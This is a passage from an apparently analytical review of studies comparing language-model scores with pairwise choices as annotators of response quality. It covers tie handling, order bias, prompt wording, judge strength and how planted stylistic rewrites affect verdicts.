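Some evidence also suggests that scores do better even without a strong order bias. On helpfulness, Gemma-2-27B's choices matched the human label in 67.28% of pairs with the preferred response first and 67.45% with it second, while its scores matched in 72.44%. Mixtral's choices on the same dataset reached 68.11% and 69.08%, compared with 72.35% for its scores. These figures don't rule out instability, because an annotator can reverse many verdicts in both directions and still have similar rates in the two orders. But they do show that a general bias towards one position doesn't fully explain the advantage of scores. Together with the range of models, this is the strongest case for He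 and colleagues' conclusion.

Prompt length is a less convincing explanation. A second summary adds only a sentence or two to a prompt that already has a Reddit post and 300 words of instructions, whereas a second dialogue response can add several paragraphs. Order bias is much stronger on summaries, though it should be weaker there if length were the main problem. Moving the preferred response from first to second place raises average agreement from 56.9% to 76.2% on summaries, but only from 65.7% to 70.0% on helpfulness. Scores also outperform pairwise choices by more on summaries. He and colleagues report no direct test, which would add irrelevant text to the scoring prompt until it was as long as the pairwise one.

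### The missing rule for ties

He and colleagues don't explain what they did when both responses received the same score. They report separate correlations for tied pairs, so ties did occur, but they don't report how many.

The percentages show that some pairs are missing from the totals. With 1,000 pairs, an agreement rate can be 74.9% or 75.0% but not 74.97%. Of the 28 figures for scores, 26 are impossible with 1,000 pairs, and 21 are still impossible if ties receive half credit. The totals must also differ between annotators. Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-2-9B agree with people on 74.84% and 74.87% of summaries, and no shared total close to 1,000 could produce both figures because they differ by less than one pair in 1,000.

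Dropping ties would have this effect, since each annotator ties on different pairs, but so would dropping answers that the program couldn't read. Unreadable answers must account for at least some of the missing pairs, because the figures for choices show the same pattern and choices can't tie. Of the 44 agreement rates reported for a single order, 38 are impossible with 1,000 pairs. The odd percentages are therefore compatible with He and colleagues having dropped ties, but don't prove it.

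It matters a great deal whether they did, because reversed choices received half credit. To give tied scores the same treatment, let *A* be the reported agreement for scores, *C* the agreement for choices and *t* the share of pairs with tied scores. If the reported figure leaves out ties, the tie-aware agreement is

$$(1-t)A + \frac{t}{2}$$

and the lead for scores disappears when

$$t = \frac{A - C}{A - 0.5}$$

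For Qwen2-72B on summaries, *A* is 74.97% and *C* is 71.35%, so ties on 14.5% of pairs would erase the lead. The figure is 12.3% for GPT-4 on summaries and 22.4% for Llama-3.1-405B. For GPT-4 on helpfulness, it is only 0.6%.

Tie rates of this size are common. Wang and colleagues measured 17% for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. If He and colleagues dropped ties and every annotator tied on 17% of pairs, giving ties half credit would put choices ahead in 10 of the 28 comparisons. At 35%, choices would be ahead in 24, all but the four with the largest gaps. Actual tie rates would vary by annotator and dataset, so these counts illustrate how sensitive the result is to ties and are not corrected results.

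Other rules for counting ties would favor scores more. If the published figures already give ties half credit, the scores' lead stands as reported. If they count ties as wrong, the true lead is larger, but this seems unlikely where ties were common. With 17% of pairs tied, half credit would raise Llama-3.1-405B's agreement on summaries from 79.3% to 87.8%. A perfect annotator would reach only 85% if the human labels are right 85% of the time, a rate that roughly fits how often people agree with one another on these summaries.

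### Pairs on which the annotator kept its choice

The averages for AI preference also don't show how accurate some of the choices were. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-70B, which strongly favoured the second summary. Its agreement rate was 27.53% when the preferred summary came first and 93.80% when it came second. These two rates are enough to calculate a minimum for its agreement on the pairs where it chose the same summary both times.

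Assume that both rates cover the same set of pairs. Let *c* be the share on which the annotator is right in both orders and *w* the share on which it is wrong in both. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares that it gets right only when the preferred summary comes first and only when it comes second. Then

$$p_1 = c + s_1, \qquad p_2 = c + s_2, \qquad c + w + s_1 + s_2 = 1$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates. Adding the first two equations and using the third gives

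$$c - w = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

For Llama-3.1-70B, *c* is therefore 21.33 points larger than *w*. The model was wrong on only 6.20% of pairs when the preferred summary came second, so it can't have been wrong in both orders on more than 6.20%. In that worst case, *c* is 27.53%, and its agreement on the pairs where it kept its choice is

$$\frac{27.53}{27.53 + 6.20} = 81.6\%$$

A smaller *w* would give a higher figure. With *w* at 3%, for example, *c* would be 24.33% and agreement would be 89%.

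The same calculation works for any annotator whose average agreement is above 50%. The minimum is the lower of the two rates divided by one minus the difference between them. For Qwen2-72B, it is 58.42% divided by 73.46%, or 79.5%. The table lists this minimum for all eight annotators on summaries, alongside the agreement of their scores.

| Annotator | Choices, preferred summary first | Choices, preferred summary second | Minimum agreement where the choice stayed the same | Scores |
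|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 58.42% | 84.96% | 79.5% | 74.97% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71.52% | 62.37% | 68.7% | 67.32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.53% | 93.80% | 81.6% | 73.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.08% | 66.77% | 63.2% | 61.15% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.02% | 78.49% | 73.0% | 75.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.50% | 61.40% | 65.4% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 56.97% | 81.49% | 75.5% | 74.84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.43% | 80.71% | 75.2% | 74.87% |

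For six of the eight annotators, even the minimum is higher than the agreement rate for scores. On the other two datasets, the minimum is lower than that rate for all eight annotators on helpfulness and for five of six on harmlessness. But a low minimum can't show that the true figure is low, and the minimum is less informative when the two orders give similar rates.

The calculation shows that Llama-3.1-70B's 58% average combines accurate judgements on some pairs with position-driven answers on most of the rest, so the average doesn't mean the model is poor at telling which summary is better. The calculation doesn't prove that choices are better than scores on summaries, because scores might do just as well on the pairs where an annotator keeps its choice. Those pairs are at most 34% of the dataset for Llama-3.1-70B and 73% for Qwen2-72B. They are also probably easier, because a clear difference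 between two summaries is more likely to outweigh the effect of position.

The calculation assumes that both rates cover the same pairs, which is not exactly true, because the odd percentages show that some answers are missing. A few missing answers would make little difference. Even if 5% were missing in each order, in the places that would distort the result most, the minimum would still be about 78% for both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B.

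Combining the choices from the two orders would narrow the gap in practice. Scoring both responses takes two calls to the annotator, the same number as asking for a choice in both orders, but the averaged agreement rate measures how well a single choice does. Lee and colleagues combined the two choices by averaging the annotator's probabilities. If He and colleagues had done the same, they might have resolved many of the reversed verdicts correctly, but they reported only the written choices, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

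The order-by-order results also disagree with the main table on summaries, where the average of the two orders differs from the main figure for all eight annotators. Llama-3.1-70B's two rates average 60.67%, for example, but the main table has 58.13%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the averages match the main figures for every annotator, apart from rounding. The main table calls the two Llama annotators Llama-3 and the order-by-order table calls them Llama-3.1, but this can't be the cause, because their helpfulness figures match and the other six annotators' summary figures also differ.

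The discrepancy is mostly small, but on average it makes choices look about 1 point worse. It changes which form leads for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model. The main table puts scores at 61.15% and choices at 60.95%, but choices average 61.93% across the two orders, which would put them ahead and end scores' run of 28 leads.

The annotator models date from 2023 and 2024. If the steadier 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested are typical, the part of the lead that came from order bias would be much smaller today.

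### The confusing harmlessness prompt

The study's largest gaps between scores and choices are on harmlessness, and GPT-4's is the strangest. Its choices agree with people's on about 73% of pairs for both summaries and helpfulness, but on only 55.64% for harmlessness, little better than chance. Its harmlessness scores agree on 79.08%, so GPT-4 could evidently recognise a harmful response when it rated one alone.

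The wording of the pairwise prompt may be responsible. It instructs the annotator to "choose the most harmful response", but the line for the answer reads "Preferred Response=". An annotator might follow the instruction and name the worse response, or go by the answer line and name the better one, and the program that reads the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose GPT-4 can identify the more harmful response in 79.08% of pairs, the same rate as its scores. If it answers the intended question in a share *m* of pairs and names the response it prefers in the rest, its agreement is

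$$0.7908m + 0.2092(1-m)$$

This comes to 55.64% when *m* is about 0.6, so misreading the prompt in 40% of pairs would be enough to explain GPT-4's result. Agreement drops to 60.25% for Llama-3.1-405B's choices and 51.22% for Mixtral's, which the same confusion could also explain. This is an inference from the prompt and the agreement rates, because He and colleagues don't discuss the wording or publish the annotators' answers.

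The scoring prompt for harmlessness has no such conflict. It defines 1 as completely harmless and 10 as extremely harmful, then ends with "SCORE:". The general rule from He and colleagues, that the higher score marks the preferred response, can't apply here. They must have reversed it for this dataset, since agreement would otherwise be well below 50%. The pairwise prompt has an extra passage on the forms harm can take, such as stereotypes and overconfident advice, so the harmlessness comparison changes the instructions as well as the form of the judgement.

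The prompt could also explain why the order bias reverses on harmlessness. Average agreement there is higher when the preferred response comes first (67.53%) than when it comes second (59.03%), the opposite of the other two datasets. This reversal is not visible in He and colleagues' overall averages. An annotator that tends to name the second response whatever the question could produce it. On summaries, that habit raises agreement when the preferred response comes second. On harmlessness, the annotator names the more harmful response, so the same habit raises agreement when the preferred response comes first.

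Five of the six annotators with results for all three datasets fit this pattern. Qwen2-72B, Mixtral and both Gemma-2 models lean towards the second response on every dataset, and Qwen2-7B leans towards the first. Mistral-7B is the exception. The order-by-order results unfortunately leave out GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B, whose harmlessness results most need an explanation.

Without the harmlessness dataset, scores still lead in all 20 remaining comparisons in the main table, but the average lead falls from 6.6 to 4.7 points.

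### Correlations on tied pairs

He and colleagues also tested whether AI scores capture fine differences in quality. The three datasets have no human scores, so the team used scores from GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B and an existing reward model as the reference. They calculated Pearson correlations between these reference scores and the scores of four open models, first for all 2,000 responses in each dataset and then only for pairs that the open model had scored equally.

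The correlations with GPT-4's scores were about as high on tied pairs as across all responses. Qwen2-72B's correlation was 0.80 across all responses and 0.83 on tied pairs, while Mixtral's fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.64. He and colleagues take this as evidence that scoring still works when two responses are similar in quality.

The correlation on tied pairs can't show this. An annotator that gives both responses in a pair the same score hasn't said which is better. Its scores on tied pairs vary only from one pair to another, for instance when both responses in one pair get an 8 and both in another get a 2.

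Suppose an annotator scores three pairs of responses (8, 8), (5, 5) and (2, 2), and GPT-4 scores them (9, 7), (6, 4) and (3, 1). The correlation across the six responses is 0.93. If GPT-4 had preferred the other response in every pair, with scores of (7, 9), (4, 6) and (1, 3), the correlation would still be 0.93. It would also be the same if GPT-4 had reversed its preference in only some of the pairs, because the annotator showed no preference within any pair for GPT-4 to match or contradict.

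The correlation of 0.83 shows that Qwen2-72B and GPT-4 largely agree on which pairs contain good responses and which contain bad ones. A choice between two responses can't express whether both are good or bad, so the result supports one of the advantages that He and colleagues claim for scores. However, this agreement doesn't help distinguish between two answers to the same prompt, which their training method needs to do.

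The reference scores are also limited because two of the three references are language models. GPT-4 could agree with Qwen2-72B about which responses are better even if people would disagree with both. The correlations with the reward model are lower, at 0.64 to 0.69 across all responses.

### The 2026 version of the study

A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, under a new title and with a partly different list of authors. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on how to keep a policy close to earlier versions of itself during training. The abstract and list of contributions no longer include the claim that AI reward is a better form of supervision than AI preference.

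The comparison still appears in an appendix. All 28 pairs of figures are the same as in 2025, and the text still notes that scores agree with people more often than choices do. But He and colleagues now use the table mainly to justify relying on language models as annotators at all. For that purpose, whether either form agrees with people often enough matters more than which one agrees more often.

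The revision does not resolve the main questions. It still has no rule for ties. The instruction in the harmlessness prompt is still to choose the most harmful response, and the prompt still ends with "Preferred Response=". The correlations on tied pairs are unchanged, as is the argument that they show consistent scoring of similar responses. The new training experiments use a more recent annotator, Qwen3-32B, but the agreement table doesn't include it.

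The revised 2026 paper also omits the explanation based on prompt length and the results for each order. It reports the 58.13% average for Llama-3-70B's choices on summaries, but not how strongly those choices depended on the order.

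## Studies that judge the same responses by score and by choice

The result from He and colleagues went against most earlier work on AI evaluators, which had favoured choices over scores. In 2024, Liusie and colleagues argued that comparing two texts often works better than scoring each one, and Yinhong Liu and colleagues treated evaluation as a ranking problem and built the ranking from pairwise choices. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) cites both papers and gives the usual reason for preferring choices, which is that picking the better of two responses is easier than deciding that one deserves 0.81 and the other 0.86.

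Some studies report very large gains from pairwise comparison. Uehara cites a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama-3.1-8B marked essays by learners of English. Weighted kappa was 0.021 when the model scored the essays directly and 0.633 when it compared them in pairs. But a kappa of 0.021 is barely above chance, so the scoring method may have failed. Weighted kappa also falls when an annotator ranks essays correctly but marks them all too high or too low, so it measures more than ranking.

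Recent studies that judge the same texts by score and by pairwise choice give mixed results. The results depend largely on how the studies obtain the scores and who supplied the reference labels.

### Landesberg's 7,000 pairs

Landesberg compared scores and choices in a study of judges that pick the best of several responses. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had five responses from Meta's Llama models. Four came from a 70-billion-parameter model: two with the same instructions, one with different standing instructions, and one after the model was told to be unhelpful. The fifth came from a 405-billion-parameter model.

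The comparison covers 7,000 pairs of these responses, including 500 easy controls that pair an ordinary response with an unhelpful one. Landesberg reports using GPT-5 as the judge for both scores and choices. It had to score each response with a whole number from 0 to 100, without an explanation. When choosing between two responses, it had to answer A, B or tie and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Each response also had a stored reference score between 0 and 1, and the response with the higher one counted as better.

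| | Ties | Agreement without ties | Tie-aware agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Choices | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Choices lead scores by 6 percentage points when ties are excluded and by 20 when ties get half credit. The judge could have used 101 scores but used only about 20, and it gave both responses the same score in most pairs. The prompts encouraged this difference, because the choice prompt told the judge not to call a tie unless the responses were "truly indistinguishable", while the scoring prompt didn't mention ties.

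In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, the reference labels favoured one response. When asked to choose, the judge picked a response in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3%, where the reference scores were close, to 94.1%, where they were far apart.

Choices also seem to have been more accurate than scores on pairs where the judge gave the two responses different scores. Landesberg doesn't report this, but we can estimate it from the other figures. If tie-aware agreement covers only pairs with different reference scores, there were about 6,280 such pairs, and the judge gave different scores in about 2,620 of them. Scores were right on 75.2% of those 2,620, and choices must have been right on roughly 82% to 85%. By the same estimate, ties in the judge's scores account for about four-fifths of the choices' overall lead.

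The easy controls don't explain the gap either. If scores and choices were both correct on all 500 controls, tie-aware agreement on the remaining pairs would be about 57% for scores and 79% for choices.

The last column, recovery, measures how much a judge improves the selection of responses. It is the share of the possible gain over random selection that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{average quality of judge's picks} - \text{average quality of random picks}}{\text{average quality of best responses} - \text{average quality of random picks}}$$

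In one of Landesberg's examples, four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74, so always picking the best response would gain 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same score has to pick at random, so it achieves none of that gain on average. A judge that always picked the second-best response would get 0.70, which is worse than random, even though it would be right in two of the three comparisons between that response and the others.

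With only two candidates, recovery is closely related to tie-aware agreement. Compared with a random pick, a correct pick gains half the difference in quality between the two responses, a wrong pick loses half of it, and a tie gains nothing on average. If the difference were the same in every pair, recovery would equal (2 × tie-aware agreement) − 1. This formula gives 61.2% for choices, which matches the reported figure, and 21.0% for scores, compared with a reported 21.1%.

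But the differences varied between pairs, and the judge's choices were more accurate where they were large. A recovery rate that took this into account should be higher than 61.2% for choices. Landesberg may therefore have calculated recovery from tie-aware agreement, in which case the last two columns show the same result on two scales.

### Reference labels that are probably not human

Landesberg takes the reference scores from an earlier project and doesn't say who or what produced them, but it was probably GPT-5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with responses from the same five Llama set-ups. Its reference labels are GPT-5's scores from 0 to 100, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Sood, who reanalysed a public sample of that dataset, also reports that GPT-5 supplied the labels. If the 2026 study reused those labels, its agreement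 rates measure how often the judge agreed with GPT-5 rather than with people.

It is also unclear which model was the judge in the 2026 study. The study names GPT-5, but it may have reused the 2025 study's scores under test too, and those came from GPT-4.1-nano, a model about 16 times cheaper. The main judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.47 with the reference labels. GPT-5.2, a close relative of GPT-5, reaches 0.87 on a sample of the same prompts, and GPT-5 should do at least as well, since the reference labels are its own earlier scores. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's scores achieved 79.8% recovery in choosing among four responses, while the main judge, supposedly the same model, achieved 21.0% on the full set.

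The temperature settings support the same conclusion. Landesberg lists GPT-5 at temperature zero, but Landesberg and Narayan, who used that setting for GPT-4.1-nano, say it was unavailable for GPT-5 when they ran their experiments.

If the scores did come from GPT-4.1-nano and the choices from GPT-5, the table above compares a weak model's scores with a strong model's choices. Much of the 20-point gap could then come from the difference between the models. This is an inference from the published figures, and neither paper discusses it. It would affect all of Landesberg's results for GPT-5 scores on the full set of prompts. The high tie rate would still hold, but for GPT-4.1-nano rather than GPT-5.

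### Choosing among four responses

A training method or a chatbot may need to pick from more than two responses. Scoring four candidates takes four calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes six, and each prompt contains two responses. Landesberg tested both approaches with GPT-4.1-mini and, in a smaller pilot, with GPT-5. The table gives the recovery rates.

| Judge | Prompts | Scores | Choices, all six pairs | Choices, four of the six pairs |
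|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scores did better than choices with both judges and used fewer tokens. Comparing all six pairs took 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring did with GPT-4.1-mini, and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5. Only the four-pair version compares the two methods at equal token use, and it is a simulation of what choices could achieve.

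The samples are small, and Landesberg gives no confidence intervals. With both judges, four comparisons gave better results than six, which is odd because extra comparisons should normally help. Chance could explain this, and so could order bias, since Landesberg doesn't describe presenting the pairs in both orders.

Landesberg's larger test with four candidates gave the opposite result. On 3,741 prompts, recovery was 20.7% for the scores and 51.3% for the available choices combined into a ranking. But this test reused the 7,000 pairs, so it had on average fewer than two of the six possible comparisons per prompt. It also reused the scores that may have come from GPT-4.1-nano. If they did, the two results would no longer conflict, because choices would have led only where a stronger model made them, while scores would have led in both tests where the same model scored and chose.

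### Scores that match human choices

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of AI-made labels by using three collections of political texts that people had already compared in pairs. The annotators had picked which survey answer expressed more fear about immigration, which campaign advertisement was more negative, or which congressional statement contained more grandstanding. Each collection contains between 6,489 and 38,348 human choices.

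Five open models then judged the same texts by score and by choice. For AI reward, each model rated one text at a time from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For AI preference, each model chose between two texts, and the researchers averaged its probabilities for each choice over both orders of presentation. The comparison is fairer than most because both methods keep the model's uncertainty.

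The table shows how often four of the models matched the human choices, after seeing five worked examples in the prompt.

| Annotator | Fear: scores | Fear: choices | Negativity: scores | Negativity: choices | Grandstanding: scores | Grandstanding: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 75% | 73% | 79% | 77% | 65% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 73% | 81% | 74% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 77% | 77% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 68% |
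| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77% | 77% | 81% | 81% | 67% | 67% |

The two small models agreed with people more often when they scored. For the two larger models, the form made almost no difference.

Licht and colleagues also used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the human choices into a ranking. On campaign advertisements, Qwen-2.5-72B's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this ranking, even without worked examples, compared with 0.85 for experts' direct scores. So scores can closely match a ranking based on people's choices.

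The result depended on averaging. When the models' most probable whole number was used as the score, choices generally gave better measurements. This makes He and colleagues' result harder to explain, because their annotators also wrote a single whole number, yet those scores agreed with people more often than choices did. The two studies would be easier to reconcile if He and colleagues dropped tied pairs. Differences in the prompts and in how the studies handled order bias could also contribute to the disagreement.

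Scores did less well at showing how far apart two texts were. The researchers measured the average absolute difference between the models' values and those derived from human choices, which reflects spacing as well as order. For all four models in the table, values derived from AI choices were closer to the human values on fear and grandstanding, while scores and choices did about equally well on negativity. With Qwen-2.5-72B on grandstanding, the average difference was 0.19 for choices and 0.29 for scores. This weakens the argument that scores are better because they contain margins, since a large set of choices can also provide margins, and here those were often more accurate.

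However, each text appeared in about 20 to 38 comparisons on average. A response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one or a few, all with responses to the same prompt, which leaves much less information for estimating a margin. The reference values were also estimated from choices with the same statistical model, which may have favoured the values estimated from AI choices. The texts differ in only one quality of interest, whereas a judge of chatbot responses has to weigh several at once, including accuracy and clarity.

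### Ways to obtain finer scores

A longer scale may not solve the tie problem, because annotators tend to leave most of it unused. In the public sample that Sood reanalysed, GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of responses a score of exactly 0.85 on a 101-step scale. Licht and colleagues found the same bunching on a nine-point scale, where Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

In a simulation by Landesberg, the bunching of scores mattered more than the number of steps. With the judge's accuracy held fixed, recovery was 57.6% for continuous scores, 54.9% for 20 steps, 51.1% for 10 and 40.8% for 5. A judge that spread its scores over 20 values would therefore lose very little. But telling a model to spread its scores out doesn't achieve much. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, explicitly encouraged AI judges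 to give extreme scores, and the standard deviation of the scores rose by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

Averaging a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, improved accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it helps less when the model puts nearly all its probability on one score. Licht and colleagues found this with Llama-3.3-70B, whose averaged scores remained almost as bunched together as its whole-number scores. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was less certain, so averaging smoothed its scores more.

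The average can also be hard to calculate with commercial models. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, at least one of the nine possible scores was usually missing from that list for more than 90% of texts. Leaving out the missing scores may do little harm because their probabilities are low. GPT-4o's results were comparable with those of the open models.

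Developers who can't see the judge's probabilities can ask for a score several times and average the answers. Landesberg collected five scores per response on 500 prompts with four candidate responses each. Averaging reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the highest score from 99% to 29%. The judge's accuracy in finding the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, because it often still picked a wrong response after the tie was broken.

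Scoring each of four responses five times takes 20 calls per prompt. Landesberg also simulated a version that scores each response once and repeats the scoring only for the top two, and only when their scores are close. This version reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.

Examples, rubrics and reference answers all give the annotator a clearer idea of what a score means. A reference answer also gives the annotator something to compare the response with, which makes scoring more like choosing. In tests by Licht and colleagues, five worked examples raised Qwen-2.5-7B's rank correlation on immigration fear from 0.63 to 0.81. Choosing examples to illustrate particular points on the scale did not consistently improve results further. Asking for reasoning before the score helps less reliably, and in Landesberg's test on 300 prompts it lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

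A second measure is useful for breaking ties only if it tracks quality. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores for response length. Recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, but agreement on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points because length had broken ties and reordered responses for reasons unrelated to quality. Uehara had more success with recordings of language learners. A composite of speech measures, such as pauses and speaking rate, correlated at 0.76 with the human ratings, and adding a language model's coarse fluency score raised the correlation to 0.82. The combination worked well because the model sorted speakers into broad groups and the speech measures separated speakers within them.

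Finer scores can't fix a judge that ranks responses badly. Landesberg shows that under idealised conditions, with normally distributed quality and no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality. The main judge's within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which would give a recovery of 27% under those conditions, but its actual recovery was 21.0%. Ties and other departures from the ideal therefore account for about 6 points of the shortfall from full recovery, and the judge's poor ranking of responses accounts for the other 73.

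The probabilities behind an AI preference can be inaccurate too. On 490 pairs, Landesberg compared the probability the judge stated in words with the one calculated from its token probabilities. The stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 percentage points and the token probabilities by 27. When the token probabilities gave response A about a 98% chance of being better, it was better only 61% of the time, so margins calculated from such probabilities would be far too large.

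### When each form has the advantage

Whole-number scores tie most often on similar responses. In the small set of same-prompt pairs that Sood examined, GPT-4.1-nano's scores tied in 12 of 14 pairs when the same model had written both responses under the same instructions, in 9 of 15 when the instructions differed, and in 2 of 20 when one response was deliberately unhelpful. The scores were right on 22 of the 26 untied pairs, including all 18 with an unhelpful response but only 4 of the other 8.

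Sood concludes that language models are better at comparing responses than at measuring them. But the study doesn't test this against direct choices, because all its comparisons come from subtracting one score from another.

Tied scores on similar responses are a problem for training because one policy writes all the candidates for a prompt. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts, with four responses to each from one Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied in 69.4% of pairs, and recovery was 2.2%. However, the sample is tiny and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. A direct choice at least gives an answer on such pairs, as does an averaged score.

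**The strength of the annotator.** Landesberg had five models score responses to about 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts. The table adds approximate tie-aware agreement, calculated from the tie rates and the agreement without ties.

| Judge | Ties | Agreement without ties | Tie-aware agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 47.7% |
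| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54% | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest agreement when ties are excluded, but GPT-5.2 is about 9 points ahead when ties count as half right. GPT-5.2 gave both responses the same score much less often, so it would gain less from choosing between them directly. Its lead may be partly due to its similarity to GPT-5, if GPT-5 did supply the reference labels.

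For weak annotators, how the score is read matters most. In the essay study that Uehara cites, Llama-3.1-8B did far better with pairwise comparisons than with direct scores, which barely agreed with the human marks. With averaged scores and worked examples, however, the same model did better by scoring than by choosing on all three of Licht and colleagues' collections.

Some texts are hard to score even when people's judgements of them follow a clear pattern. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. They converted the ratings into 5,000 pairs, with both hypotheses in each pair rated by the same scientist, and tested whether AI scores put the hypotheses in the same order. The AI scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Scores from a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the literature matched the scientists'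 order on novelty in only 43% of pairs.

A result below 50% could mean the model tended to prefer the less novel hypothesis, or that some of its tied scores counted as wrong. Bao and colleagues removed ties before the test, but they don't say whether the ties were in the scientists' ratings, the AI scores or both. The scientists' ratings weren't just noise, because a much smaller model trained on them reached 69% on novelty in biology.

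Ties matter much less when the aim is to compare models rather than individual responses. Landesberg and Narayan averaged GPT-4.1-nano's scores for each of the five Llama set-ups and checked the order of every pair of set-ups. Without any correction, the averages were in the right order 90.9% of the time. Small differences that don't appear in the scores for one prompt can still show up in an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts.

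As the number of responses grows, the number of pairwise choices rises much faster than the number of scores. Two responses need one choice or two scores, but eight responses need 28 choices or 8 scores, and 56 choices if the annotator sees every pair in both orders. Developers can skip some pairs, but then they have to infer the full ranking from fewer judgements. Scores are therefore more practical for Direct Advantage Regression and similar methods, which generate several responses to each prompt during training, even if choices match human judgements slightly more often.

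## Experiments that plant flaws in the responses

An agreement rate counts an annotator's errors but doesn't show what caused them. When GPT-4 and the human label favor different summaries, GPT-4 may have misread the post or preferred the longer text. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing one response in a way that shouldn't improve it, such as making its tone more confident, and asking for the judgement again. If the response now wins, the new tone is the likely reason. They can test scores and pairwise choices with the same change to see which it affects more.

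In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) planted flaws by having a model rewrite responses in three styles. The assertive version sounds certain and authoritative, the prolix version uses dense academic language, and the sycophantic version is exceptionally polite and accommodating. The researchers told the model to leave the facts alone and not to correct any mistakes.

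### One altered pair

A prompt in their first dataset asks whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year. The answer must not say "yes" or "no", must use bullet points and must contain more than five capitalised words. The original response meets these requirements in a neutral tone, describing icy landscapes and harsh winters. The assertive version gives much the same information but opens with a warning about extreme cold and says that the Arctic "IS UNFORGIVING".

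The annotator's instructions are to judge only whether a response follows the formatting rules. If both versions follow them equally well, they should get the same score, and a pairwise comparison should end in a tie. A preference for the assertive version would be an error caused by tone.

But this rewrite, which should have been harmless, breaks the rule against saying "no". It calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart" and says summer offers "NO REAL WARMTH". An annotator that prefers it is making a worse mistake than the experiment assumes, and one that scores both versions the same has missed a real difference.

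Having people check the edits would catch such problems. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals, and each pair received three ratings. Only two of the study's seven manipulations changed the prose, and the other five added notes or citation markers.

### How often the verdicts changed

The Arctic prompt is one of 400 that Tripathi and colleagues adapted from IFEval, a test of instruction-following with rules that a program can check. Their second dataset was MT-Bench, whose open-ended responses can't be checked this way. For MT-Bench, they first recorded which response the annotator preferred, then rewrote the other one and asked again. The annotators were two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often the rewritten response became the preferred one, averaged over the four models.

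| Rewrite | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolix | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophantic | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 70-billion-parameter Llama changed its choice in 37.8% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the 3-billion-parameter version.

The experiment does not control for the effect of rewriting itself. A neutral paraphrase might also change some verdicts, particularly on close pairs. Lukassen and colleagues included a similar control when they tested whether notes about an assistant's identity, such as "refugee", would bias typed decision models. A "software engineer" note changed about as many verdicts as the identity notes did, so the effect came from adding a note rather than from the group it named.

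Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote only the losing response, so an annotator that dislikes an assertive tone would keep its original verdict every time and look robust. Lukassen and colleagues showed how misleading changing only the losing response can be by adding invented citations to either response. The typed decision models marked down whichever response had the citation, so their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when it was on the worse response and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

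### Salience or a coarse scale

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains the weakness of pairwise choices with a job interview analogy. An interviewer choosing between two candidates may favour the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. Similarly, an annotator who sees two responses together can easily notice a difference in tone or length and may give it too much weight. An annotator who sees only one response has to compare it with the instructions instead.

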